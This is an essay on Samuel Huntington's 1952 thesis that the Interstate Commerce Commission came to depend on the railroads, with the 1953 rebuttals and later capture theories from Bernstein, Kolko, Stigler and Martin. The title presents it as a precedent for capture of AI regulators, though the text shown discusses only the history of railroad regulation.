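# Huntington's "The Marasmus of the ICC" as a precedent for the capture of AI regulators

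## The Interstate Commerce Commission and Huntington's account of its decline

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) was the United States agency that regulated railroads and, in its later decades, trucks, buses, barges and coastal ships. Congress created it in 1887 and abolished it effective January 1, 1996. In April 1952 Samuel Huntington, a young instructor in government at Harvard who much later wrote *The Clash of Civilizations*, published "The Marasmus of the ICC" in the *Yale Law Journal*. He argued that the commission had come to depend on the railroads for its political survival and was declining as a result.

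Scholars now call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates at the expense of the public. The same worry comes up in proposals for regulating AI. Huntington did not use the term but wrote of "affiliation" and "dependence", meaning that an agency needs political supporters and has to give them something in return.

### The commission and its powers, 1887 to 1920

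In the years after the Civil War, the railroads were private and unregulated. Several lines might compete for long-distance traffic, but a shipper could usually use only one railroad for a short haul. Railroads also gave rebates to their largest customers. Farmers suffered most, according to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, because they shipped too little to bargain for the same terms.

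States tried to regulate the railroads before Congress did. In the 1870s, legislatures in the West and South passed laws to control them under the influence of a farmers' movement called the Grange, and the Supreme Court upheld state control in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). The Court withdrew much of this power in the *Wabash* case of 1886, when it struck down an Illinois law against charging more for a short haul than for a long one and held that only Congress could regulate commerce between the states. This left interstate freight without a regulator, and Congress acted within months.

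The Interstate Commerce Act of February 1887 required "reasonable and just" charges. It banned rebates and undue preferences, restricted charging more for short hauls than for long ones, and outlawed pooling, in which competing railroads divide traffic or revenue. Railroads had to publish their rates and give ten days' notice of an increase. A five-member commission was to enforce the act. It could call witnesses and demand company papers, but it could not set rates.

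The president appointed the commission's members with the Senate's consent, eventually for six-year terms, and could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress allowed no more than three members from one party and barred anyone who worked for a railroad or owned its stock or bonds from serving.

The ICC became the first federal independent regulatory commission and a model for many later ones, according to the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act*. Such commissions are multi-member agencies outside the executive departments, whose members the president traditionally could not remove at will. That protection has since weakened. Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission the same removal clause as the ICC in 1914, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). On June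 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three that the clause violates the Constitution and overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). That precedent still stood when Huntington wrote.

The ICC was weak for its first twenty years. The railroads fought it in court and often won. In the *Maximum Rate Case* of 1897, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that the commission had no authority to prescribe future rates. President Theodore Roosevelt pressed Congress for a stronger law, and pro-railroad senators spent months in 1906 adding amendments to the bill. According to the National Archives' *Hepburn Rate Bill*, none of them fundamentally changed it. The bill became law that June.

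The Hepburn Act let the ICC set maximum future rates after holding a hearing and ruling against the existing rate. It also enlarged the commission, extended its authority to express companies, sleeping cars and oil pipelines, and stopped railroads from owning the goods they carried. Congress did not define a reasonable rate. The encyclopedia entry *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)* explains that this left the courts to apply their own rule that a railroad must earn a fair return. The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 broadened the ICC's rate powers, and the Panama Canal Act of 1912 gave it some authority over railroads that owned competing shipping lines.

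### Agency support, viability and marasmus

Huntington began by comparing government agencies to living organisms that must adapt or die.

1. The president, other agencies, members of Congress, interest groups and the general public all make demands on an agency. Some of them support it and others oppose it.
2. An agency is viable as long as its support outweighs its opposition. It needs that surplus to keep its legal powers (or enlarge them), to fend off attempts to abolish it or put it under somebody else, and to get its budget through Congress.
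3. The political strength of these groups rises and falls over time, for reasons that mostly have nothing to do with the agency.
4. To stay viable over a long period, then, an agency must shift its sources of support as political strength shifts.
5. An agency that fails to do so loses support relative to opposition. Huntington called this condition administrative marasmus.

"Marasmus" is a medical term. Huntington quoted a dictionary that defined it as a "gradual and continuous wasting away of the bulk of the body", from a Greek verb meaning to waste. Doctors now use it for a severe form of malnutrition, which fits Huntington's argument fairly well, since the agency he describes declines for lack of political support.

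Marasmus is an agency's loss of powers, money and standing, whereas capture concerns whom the agency serves. An agency that served one industry could flourish if that industry was strong enough to protect it. An agency could also decline because it stayed loyal to a group that nobody would call a captor, such as farmers.

The general idea was already current in political science. Huntington cited a textbook by Herbert Simon, Donald Smithburg and Victor Thompson, and work by Norton Long and David Truman. His article applied the idea to one agency over sixty-five years, long enough for the agency's supporters to change.

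### The two periods

Huntington argued that from 1887 to the First World War, the ICC depended on support from the groups that had created it. Farmers and commercial shippers were the main force behind the Act of 1887, helped by public disgust at railroad finance. President Cleveland endorsed the law and added to the commission's prestige by appointing a respected judge, Thomas Cooley, as one of its first members. The railroads and the courts opposed the commission. Farmers and shippers then won the Hepburn Act with Roosevelt's support, and Huntington placed the peak of the commission's power and prestige in the decade that followed. One scholar he cited put its public standing close to the Supreme Court's. During that decade, it refused most of what the railroads sought in general rate increases.

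After the war the commission lost this base of support, partly because of its own success. It had ended the worst discrimination, and the railroads had decided they were better off accepting regulation than fighting it. With less to complain about, shippers took less interest in politics. Americans were also moving to the cities, which reduced farmers' political influence, and Presidents Harding and Coolidge had little desire to restrict business.

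Huntington quoted a prediction made in the 1890s by Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who served as President Cleveland's attorney general. Olney expected the commission to become "a sort of barrier" that protected the railroads from the public and from hasty laws against them. In Huntington's account, Olney saw this much earlier than the industry as a whole, which adopted his view only after the commission had shown that it could harm the railroads.

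Congress had set up the commission to restrain the railroads, but it now also made the commission responsible for keeping them solvent. The Transportation Act of 1920 told the ICC to set rates so that the railroads as a whole would earn a fair return on the value of their property. It gave the commission power over minimum rates as well as maximum ones, and over new lines, abandoned lines and the issue of railroad securities. It also allowed the ICC to approve pooling, which the Act of 1887 had prohibited. The commission was to draw up a plan for merging the railroads into a limited number of systems, and the government would recapture excess profits to help the weaker lines.

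As its old supporters faded, the commission "turned more and more to the railroad industry itself". Huntington also gave a practical reason for this turn. As the ICC's duties multiplied, it needed the cooperation of the companies it regulated to carry them out. The change took most of a decade. Huntington dated the loss of farmer and shipper support to the years from 1924 to 1929, and noted that the commission last refused outright a railroad request for a general rate increase in 1926.

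Huntington called the ICC's shift from relying on farmers and shippers to relying on the railroads a "successful adjustment". He argued that the commission would have become less viable without it. The railroads sustained the ICC until the Second World War and helped it to grow. With their backing, it gained authority over trucks and buses in 1935 and over barge and shipping lines in 1940, and it defeated a 1937 proposal to place the regulatory commissions inside executive departments.

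The railroads could still protect the ICC in 1950, when President Truman sent Congress plans to concentrate administrative authority in the chairmen of several commissions. Railroad witnesses and their allies dominated the hearings, and the Senate blocked the plan for the ICC by 66 votes to 13. Huntington wrote that five other commissions succumbed to the reform. This overstates the contrast a little, since his own footnote records that the Senate also blocked the plan for the Federal Communications Commission. The plans for the other four took effect.

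Huntington attributed the ICC's marasmus to its failure to change supporters a second time, as it had successfully done after the First World War. In the mid-1920s, commercial transportation had more or less meant railroads. By 1952, trucks and aircraft had taken a large and growing part of the business, many firms carried their own goods, the South and West had developed, and defense planners had become important customers. The railroads were still big, but they were in decline, and their political influence was shrinking with their share of traffic.

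Railroad support helped the commission less each year, even if the railroads remained loyal, because they were losing influence in Washington. The favors that kept them loyal also antagonized their competitors, whose influence was growing. Huntington thought the commission had favored the railroads in its rate decisions, its attitude to antitrust law and its handling of trucks and barges in return for their support. The truckers wanted a separate commission for each form of transport, most barge and shipping lines had never accepted ICC control, and the airlines had kept the commission out of their industry.

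Huntington listed other symptoms of the commission's decline. Farm groups were hostile to it, and so were parts of the government that answered to a wider public than the railroads, such as the Commerce and Interior departments and the antitrust lawyers at Justice. Congress had called in 1940 for "fair and impartial regulation of all modes of transportation", and Huntington believed the commission was applying the law in a way Congress had not intended. It had also grown passive, with slow, court-like procedures and no transportation policy beyond giving the railroads what they wanted. In 1950 a new office in the Department of Commerce had begun to take over the leadership the ICC was giving up.

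Huntington conceded that the railroads might continue to give the ICC powerful support for the immediate future, and claimed only that it must *eventually* become unviable. He closed by quoting a Supreme Court opinion of 1910 to argue that a commission's outlook must be as wide as the interest of the whole country, both to survive and to make good policy. His own history complicates this principle, because by his account the ICC had done very well for some two decades while relying on one industry. His theory gives an agency a reason to follow whoever has political strength, which may or may not be the public.

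The second period is also hard to interpret because the Act of 1920 ordered the ICC to look after railroad earnings. A commission that merely obeyed the law would have grown friendlier to the railroads whether or not it needed their political support. Huntington's sources were published decisions, congressional hearings, annual reports and the trade press. They show that the railroads praised and defended the commission and that it frequently decided in their favor. They do not show that commissioners made these decisions in return for the railroads' support, so the exchange remains a plausible inference.

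### Dependence without bribery

Huntington's account does not depend on corrupt officials. In *The ICC Re-Examined*, his 1953 reply to critics in the same journal, he wrote that the ICC's general policies had "irresponsibly" benefited one interest group, but that in its decisions on specific cases there had never been "anything remotely resembling improper influence or scandal". He treated this clean record as part of the problem, because Congress had put the commission beyond the reach of elected officials to keep politicians from meddling in individual cases, and this had also freed its general policies from democratic control.

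The safeguards of 1887 apply to commissioners as individuals. The ban on owning railroad stock keeps them from profiting personally, and the fixed term and limit on removal protect their jobs. None of these safeguards protects the agency's budget or statutory powers, which Congress can change at any time. Even a commission of entirely honest people would therefore need allies to defend its budget and powers.

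Huntington also insisted in 1953 that this kind of analysis was "ethically neutral". He wrote that observing that an agency must do something to keep its support is quite different from holding that it is justified in doing it. He had been less detached in the original article, where he argued that a commission that depended on one narrow interest had lost its claim to independence. He wanted the ICC broken up and its regulatory work placed under the Secretary of Commerce.

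## Huntington's evidence and the objections of 1953

Huntington described a trade in which the railroads gave the ICC political support and received favorable decisions. He wrote that "in the rough world of competitive politics nothing comes for free", and most of his article documents that support and those decisions.

Two critics answered Huntington in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1953. Charles Morgan, the ICC's chief carrier research analyst, wrote in a personal capacity and disputed nearly every point. C. Dickerman Williams, a former general counsel of the Department of Commerce, objected mainly to giving the commission's work to that department. In November the journal printed a further exchange, in which Huntington and Morgan argued point by point in facing columns.

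### What the railroads did for the commission

The railroads praised the ICC more warmly than regulated industries usually praise their regulators. Their trade body, the Association of American Railroads, called the commission "eminently qualified". The editors of the trade weekly *Railway Age* described "collaboration" between the ICC and the railroads, and contrasted it with the distrust between other regulators and their industries. Huntington found only one railroad spokesman who regularly criticized the commission, Robert R. Young, who was on poor terms with the rest of the industry.

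Morgan replied with a list of rulings that the railroads had opposed. The ICC had refused to allow special low rates for trainloads, severely cut the capitalization of bankrupt railroads, and given truckers more operating rights than the railroads wanted. He thought the list was at least as long as any other carrier's list of complaints. Huntington answered that nobody expected the railroads and the commission to agree all the time, and that the railroads still generally supported it. Morgan's list counts against Huntington's remark that the ICC had no transportation policy except giving the railroads what they wanted. It is weaker evidence against his claim that the railroads supported the commission, since a company can lose many rulings and still prefer its present regulator to any likely replacement.

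Huntington treated the Senate's 66-to-13 vote in 1950 against reorganizing the ICC as perhaps the best demonstration of how much railroad support helped the commission. President Truman's plans for the commissions were almost identical, yet a Senate committee had recommended blocking the one for the ICC and letting three others through. Three dissenting members, including Hubert Humphrey, called the exception a "high tribute to pressure-group tactics".

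On the same day, May 17, the Senate also rejected the plan for the Federal Communications Commission, which Huntington had wrongly counted among the reorganized agencies. The vote was 50 to 23, according to Voteview's *81st Congress > Senate > Vote 333*. Resolutions against the plans for the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Power Commission failed five days later. The vote on the power commission resolution was 37 to 36 in favor, but blocking a plan took 49 votes. No senator introduced a resolution against the plans for the Securities and Exchange Commission or the Civil Aeronautics Board.

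Huntington left the National Labor Relations Board out of the comparison because its plan also changed the position of its general counsel. The Senate also blocked that plan, by 53 to 30, according to Voteview's *81st Congress > Senate > Vote 330*, so an agency could evidently escape reorganization without the railroads' support. Huntington's better evidence is the committee's inconsistency and the eleven senators who voted to spare the ICC but to reorganize the communications commission.

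The railroads also lobbied to give the ICC power over their competitors, starting with trucks and buses in the Motor Carrier Act of 1935. The commission had written in its 1932 annual report that shippers were hardly asking for regulation of truck charges. The demand came chiefly from the railroads, who wanted minimum charges rather than maximum ones. A minimum charge stops a trucker from undercutting a railroad. Railroad representatives helped draft the legislation, while farm organizations and most truckers opposed it. The American Trucking Associations supported the legislation only after receiving assurances that a separate bureau within the ICC would enforce it. According to Huntington, the commission later stripped that bureau of many of its functions.

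Farm groups and most of the water carriers also opposed the Transportation Act of 1940, which covered barge and coastal shipping lines. By 1950 the railroads' association wanted the commission to run all federal transportation activities, including the agency that built highways. Its witness did not make it entirely clear whether these included the Coast Guard and the Weather Bureau.

Morgan did not deny this lobbying, but he argued that the railroads were pursuing their own interests and cared about the commission only incidentally. Huntington could accept that, because his theory requires only that the railroads believed a stronger ICC would serve them. The campaigns of 1935 and 1940 are good evidence that they did.

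### Freight rates and wholesale prices

Huntington's evidence for the other half of the trade relied heavily on a comparison between an index of railroad freight rates and an index of wholesale prices. C. E. Childe, a witness in a 1948 rate case, had compiled both from government data, setting each at 100 in 1913.

| Period | Freight rates | Wholesale prices | Rates compared with prices |
|---|---|---|---|
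| 1924–29 | about 165 | about 140 | about 18% higher |
| 1945 | 173.8 | 151.6 | 15% higher |
| 1949 | 231.2 | 222.1 | 4% higher |
| 1950 | 229.5 | 231.4 | 1% lower |

Huntington labeled the gap between the two lines in his graph "the price of railroad support". He inferred this by comparing how the commission behaved before and after it lost its old supporters. While the commission depended on farmers and shippers, it held rates down, even when wholesale prices began to soar in 1916, and gave the railroads no substantial relief until March 1918. After 1920 it kept rates well above their old relation to prices. Wholesale prices fell by more than 30 percent between 1929 and 1932, but the ICC granted "emergency" increases that left freight rates slightly higher than before.

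The gap had disappeared by 1950, but Huntington argued that the commission still depended on the railroads. He explained that prices had risen too fast after the war for the ICC to preserve the cushion. Regulated prices normally lag far behind sudden inflation, so he took how quickly the commission approved ten general rate increases, starting in June 1946, as further evidence of its sensitivity to the railroads.

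That is a reasonable account of the postwar years, but it means the comparison could hardly count against Huntington's thesis, since rates that merely keep up with prices are treated as a favor, just as rates above prices are. A regulated price that is slow to rise in an inflation will also be slow to fall in a slump, which could explain much of the gap in the 1930s without any favoritism. This lag is a weaker explanation for the gap of the late 1920s, several years after the price collapse of 1921.

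Using 1913 as the base year causes another difficulty. Writers sympathetic to the railroads thought the ICC had at that time been holding rates too low. If they were right, some of the later gap was the railroads catching up.

Morgan's main objection was that wholesale prices do not measure railroad costs. Railroads pay for labor, fuel, equipment and track, and these costs need not move with wholesale prices. Much of the cost of track is fixed, so a fall in traffic raises the cost of carrying each ton. The law also required the ICC to let railroads earn a fair return if they could, and Morgan wrote that on average they had earned less. Huntington replied that the issue was which interests the commission favored when it interpreted the public interest. This does not answer the objection about costs. To show that rates were generous, he would have needed to compare them with what it cost to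 run a railroad.

Morgan also pointed out that the rate index moves when railroads carry a different mix of goods, even if no rate has changed. Huntington called this criticism "quite valid" but defended the index as the best available for such a long period. He added that a better ICC index, begun in 1947, showed rates rising 25 percent by 1950 while wholesale prices rose 18.6 percent. But starting in 1947 leaves out the first burst of inflation after price controls ended. The indexes in his original article show that from 1945 to 1950 rates rose about 32 percent and prices about 53 percent.

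The ICC's individual decisions are mixed. Morgan noted that the ICC had cut rates by 10 percent in 1922, refused a general increase in the western district in 1926, granted only a small part of a request in 1931, and withdrawn a wartime increase over the railroads' opposition. Huntington quoted *Railway Age*'s statement that the commission had given the railroads "practically all that they asked for" in the most recent case. Morgan replied that the increase was still less than they had requested and had an expiration date.

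### Antitrust immunity and rate bureaus

Competing railroads set many of their prices jointly through organizations called rate bureaus. The Supreme Court had held that the antitrust laws applied to railroads and that price-fixing among competitors violated them, but the ICC considered joint rate-setting necessary and desirable.

Between 1935 and 1948 the Justice Department brought eleven major antitrust proceedings against carriers that the ICC regulated. By Huntington's count, only one of them, against a trucking rate bureau, used information that the ICC had referred to the department. The figure is suggestive, but it does not show how many violations the commission knew about and did not refer.

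The history of one agreement gave Huntington better evidence. In 1932 the major railroads west of the Mississippi agreed on an elaborate system for settling disputes over rates. Members of the ICC knew about the agreement for eleven years but never required the railroads to file it. The Justice Department learned of it in 1943 and requested a copy on April 9. The railroads supplied one on April 14, filed the agreement with the ICC the same day, and canceled it nine days later. The agreement became the basis of a federal antitrust suit against two railroad associations and forty-seven companies.

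The ICC had meanwhile been asking Congress to protect rate bureaus from such suits. In 1948 Congress passed the Reed-Bulwinkle Act over President Truman's veto. The act gave competitors antitrust immunity for setting rates together if the ICC approved their agreement.

Morgan answered that shippers had supported the bill almost unanimously and that it covered trucking and shipping bureaus too. Shippers paid the rates, so their support makes it harder to call the bill a favor to the railroads at shippers' expense. Huntington considered the benefits to others incidental, because the Justice Department's suits had mainly threatened the railroads and the railroads had pushed hardest for the bill.

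The two also disagreed about how the ICC had used its new power. Huntington wrote that it had approved all the major agreements. Morgan called this erroneous and gave a full count. Carriers had filed 44 applications by early June 1953, and the commission had decided 29. It approved 6 as submitted and 16 with conditions, dismissed 6, and denied 1. Morgan did not separate major agreements from minor ones, so his count does not refute Huntington's statement.

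### Trucks and barges

The ICC applied stricter pricing rules to trucks than to railroads. From 1937 to 1940 a trucking firm that wanted to cut its rates had to show that the lower rate was justified, while a railroad did not. In 1938 Congress made the statutory wording on this point the same for both, but the commission kept treating them differently for two more years.

The ICC also required truckers to set rates that covered their full costs, including a share of overheads, while railroads could charge as little as the added cost of carrying the extra freight. For six years it let railroads, but not truckers, quote a single rate for a mixed load of goods. In 1940 the southern railroads cut their rates on some 3,500 commodities to win back small shipments, and the ICC let the cuts take effect without suspending them for investigation, despite vigorous protests from the truckers.

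Morgan defended the rule on rate cuts by citing the Motor Carrier Act, which he read as requiring the ICC to protect trucking from ruinous competition among truckers. Huntington had acknowledged that truckers initially asked for some of the minimum rates that later restricted them. There is also an economic case for letting railroads price on added cost, because they have heavy fixed costs and any rate above the added cost of a shipment helps pay for the track. The difference in treatment after 1938 is harder to defend, because the commission was interpreting the same words in two ways.

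The railroads' purchases of trucking firms also worried independent truckers. Huntington noted that 83 of the 131 largest railroads reported some trucking operations by 1944. Morgan countered that these operations made up only 3.9 percent of the vehicle-miles of the large intercity trucking firms, which suggests the alarm was overstated.

The dispute over water transportation was partly about the old rule against charging more for a short haul than for a longer one that included it. With an exemption from the ICC, a railroad facing competition from ships at a port could cut its rate to the port and keep charging more to towns along the way. From 1930 through 1934 the railroads filed 136 applications for exemptions to meet water competition. By April 1935 the ICC had granted 88, or about 82 percent of those it had decided, and denied 19, with 29 still pending.

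Such an approval rate cannot establish favoritism. The railroads chose which applications to file, and they had little reason to pay lawyers to argue hopeless ones. The count gives a minor exemption the same weight as one that ruined a shipping line. Huntington also gave no comparable figure for the years before the commission came to depend on the railroads, so the count cannot show that the commission had become more lenient.

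Huntington also cited a change in the ICC's rules, which is better evidence. The ICC had once barred railroads from charging more for freight that had traveled part of the way by water. In the 1930s it began to allow these higher charges, and in 1947 the Supreme Court overturned its approval of them for grain that had reached Chicago by barge. Morgan replied that the justices had divided on the issue and had let an earlier ICC decision in the same dispute stand.

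In another case, barge lines waited thirteen years after filing their main complaint for a ruling on the rates they shared with railroads. Huntington thought the delay had helped the railroads. Morgan said that the uncertainty had hurt both sides and that the 1948 decision favored the barge lines. Only the railroads challenged it in court.

### Favor and the reasons for a decision

These disputes rested on a disagreement about whether anyone can identify a favor without examining the reasons for it. Morgan argued that no one can. If a railroad needs higher rates to provide adequate service, he wrote, refusing the increase does not benefit the public, and a method that counts every increase as a favor to railroads and a loss to shippers will mislead. Huntington replied that Morgan had mistaken a descriptive claim for a moral one. Huntington said he had described whom the ICC's decisions helped,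 not whether they were wise or legally correct.

This reply supports the claim that the railroads often got their way over the objections of others. But the law or the evidence may have required those decisions anyway, so the reply does not show that the ICC made them in return for political support.

The evidence for the ICC's decline drew similar objections. Huntington found that the Supreme Court had upheld the commission in about 93 percent of cases in 1936–40 and 74 percent in 1946–50. Morgan gave figures of 89 and 81 percent from the two latest annual reports, and warned that victories and defeats could bunch in any short period. Huntington also cited the fall in the commission's staff from about 2,440 in 1940 to an estimated 1,634 in 1953. Morgan blamed a general economy drive and showed that, since 1946, Congress had treated the ICC no worse than five comparable agencies. That comparison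 makes the budget cuts weaker evidence that the ICC in particular was losing political support.

### Huntington's remedy and Williams's objection

Huntington wanted Congress to abolish the ICC as an independent agency. The Secretary of Commerce would take over its executive functions, as a government reform commission under former President Herbert Hoover had recommended. Three new commissions inside the Commerce Department, one each for rail, water and highway transportation, would regulate rates and services under the Secretary's policy guidance. Huntington reasoned that a department with many constituencies would have a broader outlook than an agency that depended on one industry's support. An earlier bill, in 1947, would have moved the ICC into a new Department of Transportation, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Pre-1960s Attempts to Create a U.S. Department of Transportation*.

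In 1953 Huntington added limits on the Secretary's power. The Secretary could issue general directives but could not fire commissioners or dictate the outcome of particular cases. Williams thought this distinction would not hold in practice. He argued that whoever writes the policy that decides a case controls the decision, and that the Secretary would also have to settle conflicts among the three commissions. He expected regulation to change abruptly with each new Secretary. Huntington thought precedent and the civil service would prevent that, but Williams had worked in the department and remembered sharp changes of policy there even under the same president.

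Williams also argued that a department could become as sympathetic to the railroads as the ICC had. The Commerce Department already promoted aviation and shipping, and it worked closely with business. In May 1953 the *Washington Post* reported that the Secretary of Commerce favored a bill, which the ICC opposed, to speed up action on the railroads' requests for general rate increases. Williams wrote that if political support explained what officials did, the department must now depend on the railroads more than the commission did.

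One bill is weak evidence of dependence, and Williams was partly teasing, but Huntington's remedy did badly when Williams applied Huntington's own test to it. Huntington also acknowledged in the exchange that the ICC and the railroads had clashed over proposals to let general increases take effect on thirty days' notice. He attributed the clash to the railroads' impatience with a commission that had grown too weak to act quickly, but this does not explain why the ICC opposed the change.

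Williams conceded that a cabinet department's access to the president would reduce an agency's need for industry allies, but he preferred to keep the ICC independent and have the congressional committees oversee it more closely. Huntington thought Congress had no more control over independent commissions than over executive agencies, since it controlled the budgets, statutes and appointments of both. In his view, independence removed the president's control without replacing it.

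## From Huntington to Stigler: later explanations of the ICC and how it ended

Huntington dated the ICC's turn toward the railroads to the 1920s and attributed it to the commission's loss of its earlier supporters. Later scholars proposed other dates and causes. Some thought regulatory commissions generally become dependent on the industries they regulate as they age, while others thought the railroads had wanted federal regulation from the start. Still others doubted that anyone had proved capture.

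### Bernstein's life cycle

The political scientist Marver Bernstein published *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* in 1955, three years after Huntington's article. He thought commissions pass through four stages. During gestation, groups with a grievance campaign for a law, often for decades. The young commission then takes on the industry with some zeal, but it is inexperienced and the industry has better lawyers. As it matures, Congress and the public lose interest, and the commission settles into routine and begins to worry about the industry's health. In old age it mostly protects the industry, until a scandal or an emergency draws attention to the commission again.

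Much of this resembles Huntington's history of the ICC. But Huntington attributed the ICC's drift toward the railroads to a particular shift in its political support, while Bernstein treated such a drift as a normal part of an agency's life.

The ICC does not fit his stages very well. It was weakest in its first two decades and toughest on the railroads when it was about nineteen to thirty years old, after a new statute and President Roosevelt's backing had revived it. The politics around the ICC therefore explain its strength better than its age does.

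### Kolko and the Olney letter

In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that railroads were the leading advocates of federal regulation between 1877 and 1916. Long-distance lines kept cutting rates to win traffic from one another, and their pools broke down because members cheated. Kolko thought the railroads turned to the federal government for the stability they could not create themselves. If he was right, they had no need to capture the commission later.

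Some railroad executives did talk this way. In 1884 a vice president of the Pennsylvania Railroad wrote that most railroads "would be delighted" to let a commission set their rates if it guaranteed them 6 percent dividends, according to American Heritage's *R.I.P., ICC*. The economist John Kay quotes Charles Adams, president of the Union Pacific, who wanted a law "having a good sound, but quite harmless". But the Act of 1887 gave the railroads less than these executives had hoped for. It guaranteed no dividends, and it banned pooling, the railroads' own method of limiting competition.

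Writers on capture more often quote Richard Olney's letter, the source of the "sort of barrier" line in Huntington's article. Olney wrote to Charles Perkins, a railroad president, on December 28, 1892, advising him not to seek the commission's repeal. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss 2014) prints the main passage. Olney argued that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision, although the courts had so limited it that its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected it to "take the business and railroad view of things" increasingly as it aged, and concluded that the railroads should make use of it.

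Carpenter and Moss point out that this is one interested observer's prediction, not evidence that the commission ever behaved as he expected. It is also awkward evidence for Kolko, since a railroad president who was considering repeal five years after the Act can hardly have been pleased with it.

Olney's opinion of the commission also depended on the court rulings against it, a condition that later quotations tend to omit. Thomas Frank called the letter an "urtext of the regulatory state" in a 2009 *Wall Street Journal* column, which the blog Technology Liberation Front excerpts. Frank replaced the clause about the courts with an ellipsis. He also placed the letter after Olney had come to Washington as attorney general, but Olney wrote it more than two months before President Cleveland took office. In the 1890s, under its chairman William Morrison, the commission systematically challenged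 the railroads' rates, and the federal courts rejected its attempts to set them, according to the Cato Institute (2015). The Hepburn Act of 1906 gave the commission real power over rates, which removed Olney's main reason for thinking it harmless.

Huntington used the letter more carefully than most. He quoted one sentence of it in a footnote, taking it from a history published in 1938. His case rests on what the railroads and the commission did after 1920. Carpenter and Moss call the letter a core piece of evidence for both Huntington and Bernstein, which overstates its importance to Huntington.

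### Stigler's theory and the truck-weight test

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that capture was the normal case. He held that an industry "as a rule" acquires regulation, and that the government designs and runs it mainly for the industry's benefit. The state can force people to do things, which no company can, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new firms, hold back substitutes for its product or enforce fixed prices. It usually prefers limits on entry to cash subsidies, because new firms would enter to share the subsidies.

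Voters outnumber any industry, so Stigler needed to explain why they put up with this. He argued that each voter loses only a little from any one policy and has little reason to study it, while the industry has a great deal at stake. In return for favorable policies, the industry gives a political party votes and resources, such as campaign contributions. If a politician turned down ten large industries, all ten would work to elect someone else.

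Stigler did not think an industry gets everything it wants. As the legal scholar Cary Coglianese notes, small firms may gain more through politics than they would in the market, and some firms may fail. Stigler added that politics lets outsiders into an industry's affairs, and he called the abandonment of unprofitable rail lines a notorious example. Local communities fought to keep their trains, and the ICC could make a railroad keep running a line that lost money.

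He tested part of the theory on state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, before Congress regulated trucking. He expected three interests to shape these limits. Farmers with trucks would want high limits. Railroads would press for low ones where their own hauls were short, because trucks competed best over short distances. The public would tolerate heavier trucks where the roads could bear them. He therefore estimated this equation across the states:

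weight limit = *a* + *b* × (trucks per 1,000 farm workers) + *c* × (average rail haul in miles) + *d* × (percentage of highways with a high-quality surface)

Stigler expected *b*, *c* and *d* to be positive, and they were. For four-wheel trucks in all 48 states, an average rail haul 100 miles longer was associated with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher, and the equation accounted for half the variation among states. For six-wheel trucks, the same difference in haul was associated with a limit about 7,900 pounds higher, but the equation accounted for a quarter of the variation. Stigler wrote that all three variables were statistically significant, but road quality in the six-wheel equation had a t-value of 1.15, below the usual threshold of about 2.

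The pattern is consistent with railroad influence, but other causes could also explain it. States with long rail hauls tended to be large and thinly populated, and differed from other states in many other ways. Farmers may also have bought more trucks where the law allowed heavier ones. Laws in Texas and Louisiana are better evidence. They limited trucks to a load of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Road damage cannot explain that difference.

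Even at face value, the equation shows farmers, railroads and the public each getting part of what they wanted. The regulation also hurt the industry it applied to, trucking. The railroads were using state law against a competitor, much as Huntington thought they had used the ICC. He had listed state truck limits among the "obvious evils" that the commission was slow to deal with.

Stigler's figures on federal trucking licenses suggest that the ICC later served truckers as well, by admitting few new firms to compete with those already in the business. The number of licensed carriers in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, even though trucks were carrying far more freight. By the late 1960s, the ICC was receiving more than 5,000 applications for new licenses each year.

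### Huntington and Stigler compared

| | Huntington | Stigler |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An agency needs supporters to defend its powers and budget | An industry pays politicians for rules that benefit it |
| Timing | After the first supporters fade, which for the ICC meant the 1920s | Usually from the beginning |
| Normal case? | He claimed it only for the ICC, though his theory of support covers any agency | Yes, with exceptions |
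| Remedy | Put regulation under a department with broader support | Change the agency's political support and what commissioners gain by helping the industry |

Huntington's account fits the timing better than Stigler's, because the ICC depended on farmers and shippers for its first thirty years. Stigler could reply that shippers were the group that acquired regulation in this case. But if any organized group can acquire it, his theory is much less useful for predicting which one will.

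Huntington and Stigler agreed more about the remedy than their reputations suggest. Stigler thought that criticizing the ICC for favoring railroads made as much sense as criticizing a grocery chain for selling groceries, and that preaching to commissioners would achieve nothing. He thought only different political support and different rewards would produce a different commission. Stigler offered no plan of his own, but Huntington's plan to move regulation into the Commerce Department was an attempt to change the political support.

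### Low rates before the First World War

Albro Martin's *Enterprise Denied* (1971) is the main historical answer to Kolko. Martin argued that the ICC held rates so low before the First World War that the railroads could not raise the capital they needed, and he traced their long decline to those years.

Railroad executives had said the same at the time. In 1907 William C. Brown said that the railroads' total costs were 40 percent higher than in 1897 and that the New York Central alone needed at least $130 million of investment that year, according to dwkcommentaries' *President Theodore Roosevelt and William C. Brown’s Interactions Regarding Railroad Regulation*. In 1910 the eastern railroads asked for a general rate increase of 10 percent, as Wilson Quarterly's *Killing the Railroads* recounts, and the commission refused it in 1911.

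Railroad executives who wanted higher rates were not neutral sources on their own costs, but the ICC's refusals to grant those rates are documented. The refusals are hard to reconcile with the claim that the commission existed to run a railroad cartel. Kay's short history has the same problem, because it describes the ICC as a cartel manager from soon after the turn of the century.

Martin's argument weakens Huntington's much less, because Huntington had himself described those years as a time when farmers and shippers supported the ICC. The ICC could have kept the railroads short of money in 1911 and still protected them in 1931.

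### The Act of 1887 as a bargain

Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987), in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, argued that the Act came from a coalition of short-haul shippers and some of the railroads, and so was not a law for shippers alone or railroads alone. Their explanation centers on the Act's rule against charging more for short hauls than for long ones. They developed this view further in a 1989 article.

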